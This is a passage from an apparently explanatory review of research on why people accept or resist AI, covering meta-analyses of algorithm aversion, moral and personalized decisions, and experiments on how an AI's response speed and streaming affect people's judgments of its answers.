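Longoni and colleagues attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook what is particular about one's own case. Participants who saw themselves as more unusual resisted the AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized. It also disappeared when participants judged care for someone else, seemingly because they thought AI was good enough for the average patient but did not see themselves as average.

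That worry can be reasonable even if AI is better overall. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses 95% of ordinary cases but only 50% of unusual ones, while a doctor gets 85% of both right. If one case in ten is unusual, the AI is right 90.5% of the time and the doctor 85%. For a patient who thinks there is a probability p that their own case is unusual, the AI's chance of being right is

0.95 − 0.45p

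This falls below the doctor's 0.85 when p is more than about 22%. A patient who sees a 30% chance of being an unusual case can agree that the AI is better on average and still sensibly choose the doctor. But only a tenth of cases are unusual, so if most patients reason this way, most of them are overestimating their chance of being one.

MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) quotes a different explanation from MIT Sloan professor Jackson Lu. He argues that people have a basic desire to see themselves as distinct, and want a doctor or recruiter who sees them that way too. A patient with this desire would miss the doctor even if the AI's diagnosis were certain to be right. Proof that the AI handles unusual cases well would therefore reassure someone who fears a wrong diagnosis but wouldn't satisfy this desire.

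Pooled results give uniqueness neglect only weak support. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference for humans over AI (d = −0.21). In their online results, *Descriptive Statistics*, the average was −0.13 for AI that recognized a person's uniqueness and −0.24 for AI that did not. This difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. The preference for humans was no stronger than average in healthcare (−0.19), where Longoni and colleagues found the effect.

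### Decisions that people want a person to make

People may turn down an AI they think is more capable because they object to machines making moral decisions. A bank's model may predict defaults better than any loan officer, for example, but many people object to a machine deciding whether to take the home of a borrower who has fallen ill. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies about decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants preferred that humans make these decisions, even when the machine's decision turned out well. Bigman and Gray attribute this preference partly to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor fully feel.

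People who believe that moral judgment requires feeling may not see themselves as giving up better performance when they turn down an AI, because they think an unfeeling machine must judge badly, however good its predictions are. Researchers can check a forecast against what happened, but they can't check in the same way whether a judge was right to show mercy. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) describes a related finding by Dietvorst and Bartels that people object to algorithms making moral trade-offs because they expect algorithms to consider only the consequences. Someone who thinks that some acts are wrong whatever their results would see that as a defect in the machine's judgment.

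Li and colleagues pooled 287 results from more than 119,000 people and estimated how each feature of an AI, a task or a study was related to acceptance, with the other features held constant. Acceptance was 0.204 lower, in units of d, for tasks that involved moral decisions and 0.228 lower for tasks that involved sensitive personal data, so privacy seems to matter about as much as morality.

Zehnle and colleagues found a similar pattern across fields. The average was −0.45 in law and public safety and −0.40 in social welfare, but only −0.12 in operations and management. These fields differ in more than moral content. A court or welfare office usually makes decisions about people who did not choose to deal with it, while a manager who uses AI to plan deliveries can ignore its answer.

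### Two conditions for preferring AI

Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues developed the idea of uniqueness neglect into the Capability–Personalization Framework. It predicts that people will prefer AI when they see it as more capable than humans and think personalization is unnecessary. If either condition fails, they will prefer a human.

According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting, where AI seems more capable and personal treatment seems unnecessary. They are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, which AI does at least as well as people but which seem to call for personal treatment. Running an experiment with human participants may need little personalization, but AI has not proved competent at it.

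*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* tests the framework on 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The average d was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere. At those values, a random rating of AI would be higher than a random rating of a human 58% and 36% of the time, respectively. Both signs match the framework's predictions. However, the −0.50 average combines tasks that AI seems bad at with tasks that it seems good at but that call for personal treatment.

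In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues separate capability from personalization by splitting the tasks at the median rating for each, which gives four groups.

| How capable AI seemed | Need for personalization | d | Chance that a random rating of AI beats one of a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Low | 0.20 | 56% |
| More | High | −0.36 | 40% |
| Less | High | −0.40 | 39% |
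| Less | Low | −0.70 | 31% |

When people need little personalization, the more capable AI has an advantage of 0.90 over the less capable one (0.20 minus −0.70), or about 25 percentage points in the last column. The advantage falls to 0.04 (−0.36 minus −0.40), or about 1 point, when they need a lot. If the framework is right, a company could make its skin-cancer model much more accurate and still persuade few additional patients to use it.

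Judging roughly from the confidence intervals in the supplement, the 0.90 has a margin of about 0.3 and the 0.04 a margin of about 0.25, so capability could still have a modest effect on personal tasks. The difference between the two effects, 0.86 with a margin of about 0.4, is too large to be due to chance. It was about as large in two other versions of the analysis. When Qin and colleagues removed the studies that scored below the median for quality, the effects of capability were 0.90 and 0.05. When they removed eight outliers and grouped the tasks somewhat differently, the effects were 0.74 and −0.07.

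The table shows that where AI seems less capable, people resisted it less when they needed personal treatment (−0.40) than when they didn't (−0.70). This is odd, because needing personal treatment shouldn't reduce resistance. Without the outliers, the figures are −0.36 and −0.47, so a few extreme results probably account for much of the gap.

There is no sign that people turn down a capable AI just because a task is emotional. Thirteen coders rated how far each of the 93 decision contexts involved emotions. Among tasks where AI seemed capable, the average was 0.18 for the more emotional tasks and 0.07 for the less emotional ones, though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

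### Whose opinion of AI?

Coders rather than participants rated each decision context for capability and personalization, so people in the same context get the same scores even when they see it differently. MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may think screening résumés is impersonal and that AI does it better, while an applicant thinks it is deeply personal.

Patients who rated AI above doctors could therefore be more likely to choose it for every medical task, and the task averages could still look like those in the table. The effect could be much larger between people than the 0.04 between tasks.

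Splitting tasks at the median also means that AI can be labelled more capable at a task without being rated better than humans. This would happen if coders thought AI was worse at most of the tasks. Some of the aversion in the second row of the table may therefore be to AI that nobody considered superior. The main analysis fits the question better because its favourable group consists of tasks where people see AI as more capable than humans.

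Timing may have distorted the ratings too. The articles in the meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022, so nearly all the participants answered before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The coders gave their ratings up to two decades after the participants answered, so they may have rated AI as capable of things that few participants in 2002 would have trusted a computer to do.

Results also vary widely within each group of tasks, so the framework predicts the direction of a group's average much better than the result of any one study. Qin and colleagues estimate that between 92% and 98% of the variation in each row of the table reflects real differences between results rather than sampling error. If the results follow a bell curve, about three in ten new studies of capable AI and impersonal tasks would show aversion. In each of the other groups, roughly a fifth to a quarter would show appreciation.

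The supplement's tables add up to 414 results from 37,842 participants, less than half as many participants as in the main analysis, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Selective publication seems a less serious problem for the main finding. For personal tasks, published results were more favourable than unpublished ones where AI seemed capable, and less favourable where it didn't. That would exaggerate the effect of capability, which was still close to zero.

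### When researchers say the AI is better

Some experiments tell participants how good the AI is, which comes closer to measuring the effect of believing that AI is superior. Zehnle and colleagues grouped their results by how well the AI performed relative to the human.

| AI's performance | Number of results | d |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | 35 | −0.11 |
| Equivalent | 102 | −0.23 |
| Inferior | 28 | −0.53 |

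Better performance reduced aversion, and the gap of 0.42 between superior and inferior AI is larger than chance would usually produce. But people did not clearly prefer the superior AI. Its average has a margin of error of about 0.2, which is compatible with mild aversion, indifference or a very slight preference for AI. This table covers little more than a third of the data, because the other 275 results came without any information about relative performance.

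In Li and colleagues' full model, acceptance was 0.475 higher where people perceived the AI as more capable than humans, and no other feature had a larger coefficient. This suggests a much larger role for capability, but the estimate is only 0.260 when capability is the sole feature in the model. Only 21 of the 287 results fell into the more-capable category, and they were compared with all the others, including every study that did not mention capability, rather than only with studies of AI seen as less capable.

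Their overall average was −0.150, so adding 0.260 gives roughly 0.1 for superior AI, a very slight preference. This is close to Zehnle and colleagues' −0.11, given the uncertainty in both. Neither meta-analysis supports the idea that people strongly prefer an AI once they think it is better.

Li and colleagues convert the d of 0.475 into a 13.15% increase in acceptance by using the formula Φ(d/√2), which gives 63.15%, and subtracting 50%. The result is based on comparing randomly chosen ratings, so it does not mean that 13% more people would use the AI.

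Much of the remaining aversion may depend on which human the AI is compared with. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.27 when the alternative was an expert and 0.01 when it was not. About four in five of their results involved an expert, so "aversion to AI" in this research is typically a preference for an expert. People may have no preference between an AI and someone without special training.

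### Advice and action

A loan model can advise a loan officer or refuse an applicant by itself. Its forecasts may be equally accurate in both cases, but people accept it more readily as an adviser. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.335 lower when AI carried out a task than when it gave advice. This estimate is better supported than the one for capability because the results are split almost evenly, with 153 for AI that acts and 134 for AI that advises.

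If the two effects simply add up, letting a superior AI act on its own would cancel about 70% of the acceptance it gains from being superior (0.335 out of 0.475). Zehnle and colleagues report a similar contrast, with an average of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05, which could be zero, for AI with limited autonomy.

In the early experiments, resistance to medical AI also disappeared when the AI only supported a doctor's decision, and Bigman and Gray found that people objected less to a machine that only advised on a moral question. When a machine advises, a person can still correct its mistakes and answer for the outcome. A machine that acts may also look more like a replacement for the person who used to do the work.

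*Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools*, an article in Nature Human Behaviour, lists autonomy among five sources of resistance. The others are that AI seems opaque, unemotional and rigid, and does not belong to the human group. The pooled results support opacity less strongly. Li and colleagues found no clear benefit from showing people how an AI works, although only 7 of their results tested this. Telling people what data the AI uses was associated with slightly higher acceptance (0.143), but that could be due to chance.

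### Cold machines and embarrassing errands

Customers may think an AI is competent and still find it cold. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of customer service up to November 2025. It reports differences as correlations, where −1 would mean that every automated agent scored lower than every human and 0 would mean no difference on average. Automated agents scored lower than humans by a fairly small margin on competence (−0.133), a larger one on warmth (−0.251) and the largest on how human they seemed (−0.597).

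The evidence is mixed on whether making AI look more human leads people to accept it. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) found that a humanlike appearance improved responses to robots but worsened responses to chatbots. A face may remind people of the human qualities a chatbot lacks. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, AI with a human look or manner of speaking was less acceptable by 0.376, though only 18 results involved such AI.

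Coldness can be an advantage. A customer who needs a cream for an embarrassing rash might rather tell a chatbot than a pharmacist, because the chatbot won't form an opinion of them. Gelbrich and colleagues found that people responded much less negatively to chatbots in embarrassing situations. Miederer and colleagues found no gap in perceived competence for tasks that could hurt a customer's self-esteem, compared with a correlation of −0.163 for other tasks. According to a summary by the Chinese university NUAA, a tourism meta-analysis by Peng and colleagues found that aversion weakened or reversed in highly embarrassing situations.

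These results complicate the idea that people want humans for personal matters. The rash is personal, but the customer may not want anyone to recognize them as a unique individual. The students who avoided their teaching assistants for fear of looking incompetent were in a similar position. A task can be private or sensitive without involving what the framework calls a need for personalization, and coders who rate tasks from a short description could easily confuse the two.

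The correlation for competence also depends on whether other people are present. Miederer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.418 where bystanders could see a customer struggle, against −0.141 where they could not. They suggest that customers find machines unfamiliar, perform worse with an audience and blame the machine. A hotel guest might therefore welcome a check-in robot in an empty lobby but resent it when there is a queue.

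### Do the meta-analyses disagree about robots?

According to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, AI appreciation is stronger for tangible robots than for intangible algorithms. By contrast, Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to robots were the most negative, averaging −0.83, compared with −0.24 for algorithms. The robot average comes from only 13 results, so a few unpopular robots could have produced it.

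Gelbrich and colleagues had 264 results for robots in customer service, a much better basis. They report correlations, which a standard formula for groups of equal size converts into Cohen's d:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

| Type of AI | Correlation (r) | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | −0.167 | −0.34 |
| Chatbots | −0.122 | −0.25 |
| Algorithms | −0.105 | −0.21 |

Robots still rank last, but by a much smaller margin than in the smaller sample. Gelbrich and colleagues found that people saw robots as especially lacking in warmth and human qualities, but the differences in perceived competence between the three types could have been due to chance. In the later analysis by Miederer and colleagues, having a physical body also lowered perceived warmth and humanlikeness but had no detectable effect on perceived competence.

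These findings may be compatible because they concern different questions. Qin and colleagues describe how strong appreciation is, and their framework predicts appreciation only where AI seems capable and personal treatment is unnecessary. The other teams averaged over all the tasks in their data, including those where customers want warmth. People could welcome a robot that carries plates more than software that plans the seating, and still dislike a robot that greets them at the door.

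That explanation remains a guess until someone compares robots and algorithms on the same tasks. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) also gives restaurant service robots as its example of AI that people appreciate. Gelbrich and colleagues studied such robots too, and their larger body of evidence is the better guide to customer service robots. It shows mild aversion on average.

### Is the aversion fading?

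Aversion to AI has weakened over the past two decades, though by an uncertain amount. Li and colleagues estimate that acceptance rises by 0.020 a year. At that rate, an average of −0.150 would reach zero in seven or eight years. But the margin of error on the yearly rise is nearly as large as the rise, so the time could be anywhere from about 4 years to more than 60.

Zehnle and colleagues divided their results by period and by type of response. Judgments include ratings of how competent the AI is.

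| Period | Judgments | Feelings | Behavioural responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no figure |
| 2015–2019 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onwards | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

By the 2020s, people judged AI about as favourably as humans, but their feelings and behaviour still leaned towards humans. The gap of 0.21 between judgments and behaviour is probably more than chance, while the gap of 0.19 between judgments and feelings is less certain. This pattern is consistent with some people turning down an AI they consider at least as good as a human, but does not prove it, because different studies measured the different responses, often with different people and tasks.

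The early figures are less reliable because only 14 of the 440 results date from before 2010, while 300 date from 2020 or later. Researchers also moved on to new systems and tasks over time, so the table does not track one population's answers to the same question. Feelings were least negative in the earliest period, so they did not improve steadily.

Studies disagree on whether people's actions are less hostile to AI than their attitudes. Gelbrich and colleagues found no clear difference between automated and human agents in what customers did, such as choosing the agent or buying from the firm. In Li and colleagues' full model, however, acceptance was 0.266 lower for behaviour than for attitudes, although the unadjusted averages were close (−0.174 and −0.122). The conflict may arise partly because the two teams sorted choices, intentions and opinions differently.

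Findings on incentives also differ. In Li and colleagues' analysis, acceptance was 0.360 higher when participants could earn more by performing well, which would suggest that people turn AI down less readily when doing so could reduce their earnings. Zehnle and colleagues, however, found almost no difference between studies with and without real consequences for participants (−0.16 and −0.22).

These meta-analyses probably share many of the same experiments, so their agreement on a small average aversion is weaker confirmation than it looks. They also contain little evidence from the period when chatbots became common. The studies collected by Zehnle and colleagues and by Gelbrich and colleagues end in 2023. Miederer and colleagues extended the Gelbrich collection to November 2025, and the gap in perceived competence hardly changed, from −0.135 to −0.133. But the collection grew only from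 148 articles to 162, so even a large change in recent attitudes would have had little effect on the average.

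## Does a faster AI seem like a better one?

A person can believe that AI decides faster than people without having timed an AI system. The baker may assume this before she applies for her loan. Once she has applied, she also sees how long the bank's model takes, and an answer within a second might strike her as efficient or as careless. She is then reacting to the speed of one system on one occasion, which is different from her general belief about how AI compares with people.

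In most experiments, researchers vary how long an AI seems to take to answer, either by letting people observe the speed or by describing it, and ask what they think of the answer. They try to keep the quality of the answer the same, so they don't measure the practical benefits of speed, such as letting an AI fit more facts into a debate. The results seem to conflict at first. People trusted an algorithm's predictions less when it was slow, but they found a chatbot's answers more thoughtful when it paused first.

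### Algorithms that take too long

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven experiments with 1,928 people. In one of them, participants imagined working for a consumer goods company and predicting the sales of its products. They saw predictions from either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. They read how quickly each prediction had arrived, such as "immediately" or "after a long pause", but didn't wait for it themselves. The table shows how accurate 486 participants in the third experiment thought the predictions were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

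| Source of the prediction | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |

People's belief that the algorithm predicted better depended on speed. They rated it 1.57 points higher than the colleague when both were quick, but about the same when both were slow. This was mainly because they gave a colleague who answered at once such a low rating. The algorithm's rating was only 0.22 points lower when it was slow.

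The question's wording probably exaggerated the result for the human colleague. Participants in this experiment judged accuracy "given" the colleague's delayed or quick response, which drew attention to the time. In the first two experiments, which asked about accuracy without that reminder, slowness raised the colleague's accuracy rating much less (standardized differences of 0.25 and 0.15, compared with 0.85). Slowness lowered the algorithm's rating only slightly in all three experiments (0.11 to 0.14).

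Efendić and colleagues explain the contrast by how much effort people think a task needs. Participants thought that slower forecasters, both human and algorithmic, had put in more effort. But 81% of those asked about people said that predicting sales was difficult for a human, while 79% of those asked about algorithms said it was easy for an algorithm. Effort is a good sign in someone doing a difficult job, and participants who thought the colleague had put in more effort also thought the prediction was more accurate. For the algorithm, perceived effort and perceived accuracy were unrelated.

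This explains why people don't think better of a slow algorithm for seeming to try harder, but not why they think worse of it. The researchers suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug, but they did not test this.

Two smaller experiments, with 100 people each, varied the difficulty directly. Participants read that the forecaster had nine or ten useful facts about a student or employee, which made the prediction easy, or only one or two, which made it very difficult. For difficult predictions, people judged slow forecasts more accurate than fast ones. For easy predictions, they judged slow forecasts less accurate in one experiment and no different in the other. This pattern did not detectably depend on whether the forecaster was a human or an algorithm, though such a difference could easily go undetected in samples of 100.

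The gap in ratings between quick and slow algorithms grew as people saw more predictions. In another experiment, 236 people rated an algorithm's predictions for 12 English football matches. Some read that every prediction had been made quickly, and the rest read that every one had been made slowly. The quick predictions were rated 0.44 points higher on the first match and 0.78 points higher on the last. Ratings of the slow predictions fell over the 12 matches, while ratings of the quick ones hardly changed.

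Speed also influenced choices when small sums of money were at stake. In the last experiment, 200 people saw how many seconds the algorithm had supposedly spent on each match, roughly 1 to 3 for quick predictions and 11 to 13 for slow ones. They then picked three of the 12 predictions and earned 5 pence for each one that came true. The speeds were assigned at random, so they carried no information about accuracy, yet 63.5% of the picks were quick predictions. Americans, who knew less about English football than the British participants, picked quick predictions more often (67.6% against 59.3%).

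In some experiments, however, people responded better to a slower AI. In a supplementary study by the same team, people judged an algorithm of average expertise more accurate when it was slow. In *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) gave 116 students advice from an AI that responded either quickly or slowly. The students were less averse to the slower AI, whether the task called for quick intuition or careful thought.

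### A chatbot that pauses first

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) varied latency, the time between a request and the first part of the answer. They set it to 2, 9 or 20 seconds for 240 Americans who used AI assistants at least once a month. Once an answer began, it appeared at the same pace for everyone. Each participant did three tasks with help from the language model GPT-4o. About half the participants created something, such as a slogan, and the others gave advice, for example by improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist.

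| Latency | Thoughtfulness (1 to 7) | Noticed a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 27% |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 66% |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | 82% |

People rated the answers less thoughtful when they arrived after 2 seconds than after 9 or 20. The difference in thoughtfulness ratings between 2 and 9 seconds was small (Cohen's d of about 0.3), and waiting beyond 9 seconds made no detectable difference. Participants also rated the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, but that result is weaker. Tan and colleagues compared seven ratings, and with seven independent tests there is a 30% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

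Although a pause can make an answer seem more thoughtful, it did not detectably change how much people trusted the information or whether the answers met their expectations. People also wrote about as many prompts and copied text about as often.

Of the 140 people who had noticed a delay, about 45% said it made little or no difference to them, and 31% thought the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical fault, including one who wrote that the delay "made me question if my internet cut off". These suspicions were most common after the longest waits.

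The analysis calls for some caution because the researchers excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. That limit allowed an extra 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group and an extra 4 seconds in the 20-second group. If most of those excluded were people with slow connections in the 2-second group, the groups were no longer quite alike.

### The French lottery

Outside the laboratory, slow answers tend to be longer, to deal with harder questions or to come from models that reason more, which makes the effect of speed hard to isolate. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) got around this problem by using a random draw on compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous AI models side by side, and can vote for one or declare a tie.

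Chatbots normally stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. To save money, compar:IA began storing answers in March 2026. When a visitor asked a question that a model had recently answered for someone else, the website randomly showed either a stored answer or a new one, which appeared as the model wrote it.

The developers meant stored answers to appear piece by piece, like new ones. But a software bug shortened the pauses between pieces, so a typical stored answer appeared in full in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a typical new answer to the same set of questions. The bug created an unplanned experiment on visitors who had no reason to think about speed.

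Chen and colleagues analysed 1,005 compar:IA votes that picked a winner. Among answers to the same question, appearing instantly from storage lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. An answer that would otherwise have had an even chance would win only about a quarter of the time. The designers of compar:IA had expected faster answers to seem more fluent or reliable.

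Stored answers might have lost because their wording was worse. To check, the researchers found 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. This comparison was not fully random, because every text was streamed the first time it was shown. But the lottery, which did assign the form at random, also showed a gap of more than 25 points, so neither different wording nor incomplete randomization is likely to explain the gap.

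Voters could also attach labels to their choice. When a text appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The words were identical, so these labels can't all reflect what the text contained. They may not reflect firm beliefs either, since voters could have picked them to justify a choice they had already made.

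Part of the penalty came from the contrast with a rival answer that was still appearing. Visitors could give a thumbs-up to a single answer, and did so 5.6% of the time when both answers streamed. That rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a stored answer shown beside a streamed one, and 1.4 points lower when both answers appeared at once.

The lottery covered only questions that people repeated, and ten of them accounted for 62% of its answers. Some were simple, such as asking for the capital of France, and others were exercises that teachers may have set. Most visitors never voted. The effect could be much larger or smaller for someone who asks a chatbot their own question and needs the answer.

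### When the whole answer is slow

The lottery compares text that streams with text that doesn't. It can't show whether a streamed answer seems better or worse when it takes longer, so Chen and colleagues studied 324,029 other conversations on compar:IA in which both answers streamed. They measured how slow each answer was for its kind:

slowness = log(actual time) − log(usual time for that model, length and amount of reasoning)

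With natural logarithms, a slowness of 0 is normal and 0.7 means about twice the usual time. But an answer could still be slow because the question was unusual, and unusual questions might affect votes for other reasons. The researchers therefore used congestion, which they measured by how slowly, on average, the model was answering everyone else that day. A busy day for a company's servers delays everyone, whatever they ask. The effect of waiting is then

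effect of waiting = (effect of congestion on behaviour) / (effect of congestion on slowness)

One unit of congestion made answers 0.94 units slower and lowered the chance of a second question by 1.8 percentage points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a loss of about 1.9 points per unit of slowness (2.0 with unrounded figures). This method works only if congestion affects visitors solely through the wait. That assumption is imperfect here, because an overloaded server could also slow the rest of the website, and models did slightly less reasoning on congested days.

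Slower streaming brought no detectable gain in the votes. Estimates of the effect of doubling the time range from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, which rules out a large benefit. About 23% of visitors asked a second question, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 points. Most of that drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were around one to two minutes. Waits of 10 to 40 seconds made little difference.

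Votes only compare two answers with each other, so they can't measure this drawback when both answers are slow. A company that judged its chatbot by votes alone could make it much slower and see no change in its ranking, while its users asked fewer questions.

Visitors to compar:IA know that they are testing models, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a free service whose users let researchers collect their conversations. Slowing a typical reply from 6 seconds to 18 lowered the chance that the user sent another message by about 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 39%. The effect was clear for the older GPT-3.5 models, but for the GPT-4 generation the effect estimated from congestion could have been zero. It is also unclear why users stopped, since they may have been impatient or may have needed nothing more.

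### Work that people can see

Buell and Norton (2011) showed in *The Labor Illusion* that people can prefer a slower service if they can watch it work. In one experiment, 118 people searched for the same trip on two mock travel websites, which found the same flights at the same prices. One website gave its results instantly. The other took 30 or 60 seconds, and either listed the airlines as it searched them or showed only a progress bar. The table gives the share who preferred the slower website.

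| Wait | Work visible | Work hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

With only about 30 people in each group, these figures don't firmly establish that a majority prefers to wait. But the gap between visible and hidden work is too large to be explained by chance. According to *The Labor Illusion*, people who see work being done for them feel they owe something in return, so they value the service more.

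The amount of real work seemed to matter less than the display of it. In another experiment, a website searched either 3 or 36 sources, and Buell and Norton found no clear difference in how much people valued the site. The test was weak, with 116 people in four groups, and visible work seemed to help somewhat more with 36 sources. Even when people could see the work, ratings tended to fall as the wait grew from 10 to 60 seconds.

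Visible effort can also backfire when the result is poor. On an imitation dating website, people who watched a 15-second search and then saw an unattractive match valued the service less (2.47 out of 7) than people who got an equally unattractive match at once (3.24). A chatbot that reasons on screen for a minute and then gives a poor answer might disappoint users in the same way, though none of these studies tested this.

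A streamed answer may work like the list of airlines, by making the AI seem to put effort into the reply. It may also be easier to read, because the reader can follow along instead of facing a block of text. Chen and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. They propose an experiment in which the same text either unfolds at a readable pace or appears mostly in a final burst. Half the readers would learn that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If streaming lost its appeal for those readers, that appeal probably came from perceived effort.

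*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people judge a chatbot partly by how much effort it seems to make. Participants told a chatbot about a bad habit or a difficult feeling. For some of them, the chatbot displayed its "thinking" for five seconds before it answered. This text was a statement of good intentions, such as an aim to offer expert guidance based on evidence. Participants who saw a display about expertise found the chatbot competent and trustworthy, while those who saw no thinking said it made minimal effort. The displays contained promises as well as signs of work, so the promises may partly explain these impressions.

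### Why the results differ

The studies varied different things and measured different responses.

| Study | What varied | Effect of a slower AI |
|---|---|---|
| Efendić and colleagues | The time an algorithm was said to need for a prediction | Usually seemed slightly less accurate |
| Lebedeva and colleagues | The time an AI took to give advice | Less aversion |
| Tan and colleagues | The pause before a chatbot's first word | Seemed more thoughtful; trust unchanged |
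| Chen and colleagues, lottery | Whether the text streamed or appeared at once | Streamed text won more votes |
| Chen and colleagues, congestion | The total time a streamed answer took | Votes unchanged; fewer follow-up questions |

The type of task probably explains part of the disagreement. Predicting sales looks like a calculation, so a long pause makes an AI seem faulty, whereas advising a friend about a career looks like it should take thought. The experiments that made predictions harder support this explanation, since people then viewed slow forecasts more favorably. But the students who took advice from a slower AI were less averse to it on both kinds of task, so difficulty can't fully explain the disagreement.

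People may also have learned to interpret delays differently since 2020. Companies now offer "fast" and "thinking" versions of their chatbots, and the thinking versions spend more computation on an answer. Users who have tried both have some reason to associate a pause with quality, but they are wrong to do so when researchers have added the pause artificially.

People's judgments also depend on what they can see. Participants who read that StatCast had responded "after a long pause" saw no sign of what it had been doing, while visitors to compar:IA watched the answer appear gradually. The two results are compatible if people value work they can see but not a delay they can't explain. The result for the chatbot that paused for 9 seconds is harder to explain this way, because its users saw only a pulsing cursor. Some of them seem to have assumed that the AI was thinking during the pause.

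Finally, finding an answer thoughtful, trusting it and wanting to ask the chatbot another question are separate reactions, and delay can affect them differently. The 9-second pause raised ratings of thoughtfulness but did not change trust. Congestion reduced follow-up questions without changing votes. A company might add a short pause to make its AI seem careful, but none of these results suggests that the pause would make people trust it more, and a long one could drive them away.

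### Expecting AI to be fast

These experiments reveal little about the belief that AI decides faster than people. On compar:IA, for instance, both answers came from AI, so a voter who thought all machines were faster than humans had no reason to favour either one. One of the StatCast experiments comes closer to testing the belief. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to disregard StatCast's prediction and ask a colleague instead. The average was 3.90 when they read that StatCast had been slow, 3.48 when it had been quick and 3.54 when they read nothing about its speed. Reading that it was quick made no detectable difference compared with reading nothing about speed, perhaps because people already assumed it was quick. If so, the slow algorithm fell short of what they expected. But only 50 people were in the group that read nothing about speed, so the experiment could have missed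 a modest benefit of quickness.

The belief can also lead people to mistake a human for a machine. Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas in customer service chats, where human agents used AI to help them reply. Some customers reached these agents just after a chatbot had failed to understand them. When the agents replied unusually fast, these customers took the speed as a sign that they were still talking to the chatbot, and their mood worsened.

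Patients can expect AI to save time without trusting it to make medical decisions. Maclean, Aniq and colleagues (2026), in *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, surveyed 162 outpatients who came for scans at a London hospital network between September 2023 and January 2024. Of these patients, 68% thought AI would shorten waiting times for healthcare, and 10% thought it would lengthen them. Yet 50% said they would not trust a computer to make medical decisions, compared with 23% who would. Since 68% and 50% add up to 118%, at least 18% of the patients, and at most 50%, both expected shorter waits and distrusted a computer's decisions.

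The two opinions were still connected. Maclean and colleagues used factor analysis and found that both questions belonged to a group about usefulness and safety. The loadings (0.51 for waiting times and 0.49 for trust in decisions) imply a correlation of roughly 0.25 from that shared factor. Patients who expected AI to save time were only somewhat more likely than others to trust its decisions.

Most patients (71%) also said that doctors should be responsible when AI is used for medical decisions. They were divided on accuracy, with 36% thinking AI would make fewer errors than doctors, 29% thinking it would make more, and 35% taking neither side. A patient can expect shorter waits without believing that AI makes decisions quickly or well, for example because they expect software to take over some of the doctors' routine work.

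## Do people who rate AI highly use it more and rely on it too much?

Americans who use AI a lot tend to rate it more highly than those who rarely use it. They may use it because they think well of it, or they may think well of it because using a chatbot every day gives them more chances to see it do well. A third factor, such as a job in software, could also lead someone both to use AI and to admire it. A bank that wants customers for its loan model could win them by convincing them that it beats loan officers if belief leads to use, but would do better to let them try it if use leads to belief.

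### Why one questionnaire can't settle it

Many researchers study this link by asking people about their beliefs and their intentions in the same questionnaire. Zhu and Ding (2026), in *Why do I use generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) to seek health information?*, did this with 420 people in China in December 2025. Respondents rated statements about how competent generative AI is, how far they trust it and how willing they are to ask it about health. Zhu and Ding then fitted a model in which a belief in AI's competence raises people's intention to use it in three ways: directly, by increasing trust, and by making people feel that friends and family approve. The model's coefficients give

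0.120 + (0.314 × 0.167) + (0.249 × 0.162) = 0.213

If two people differ by one standard deviation in how competent they think AI is, the model predicts that their intentions to use it will differ by about 0.2 standard deviations. The middle term is the part of that difference mediated by trust.

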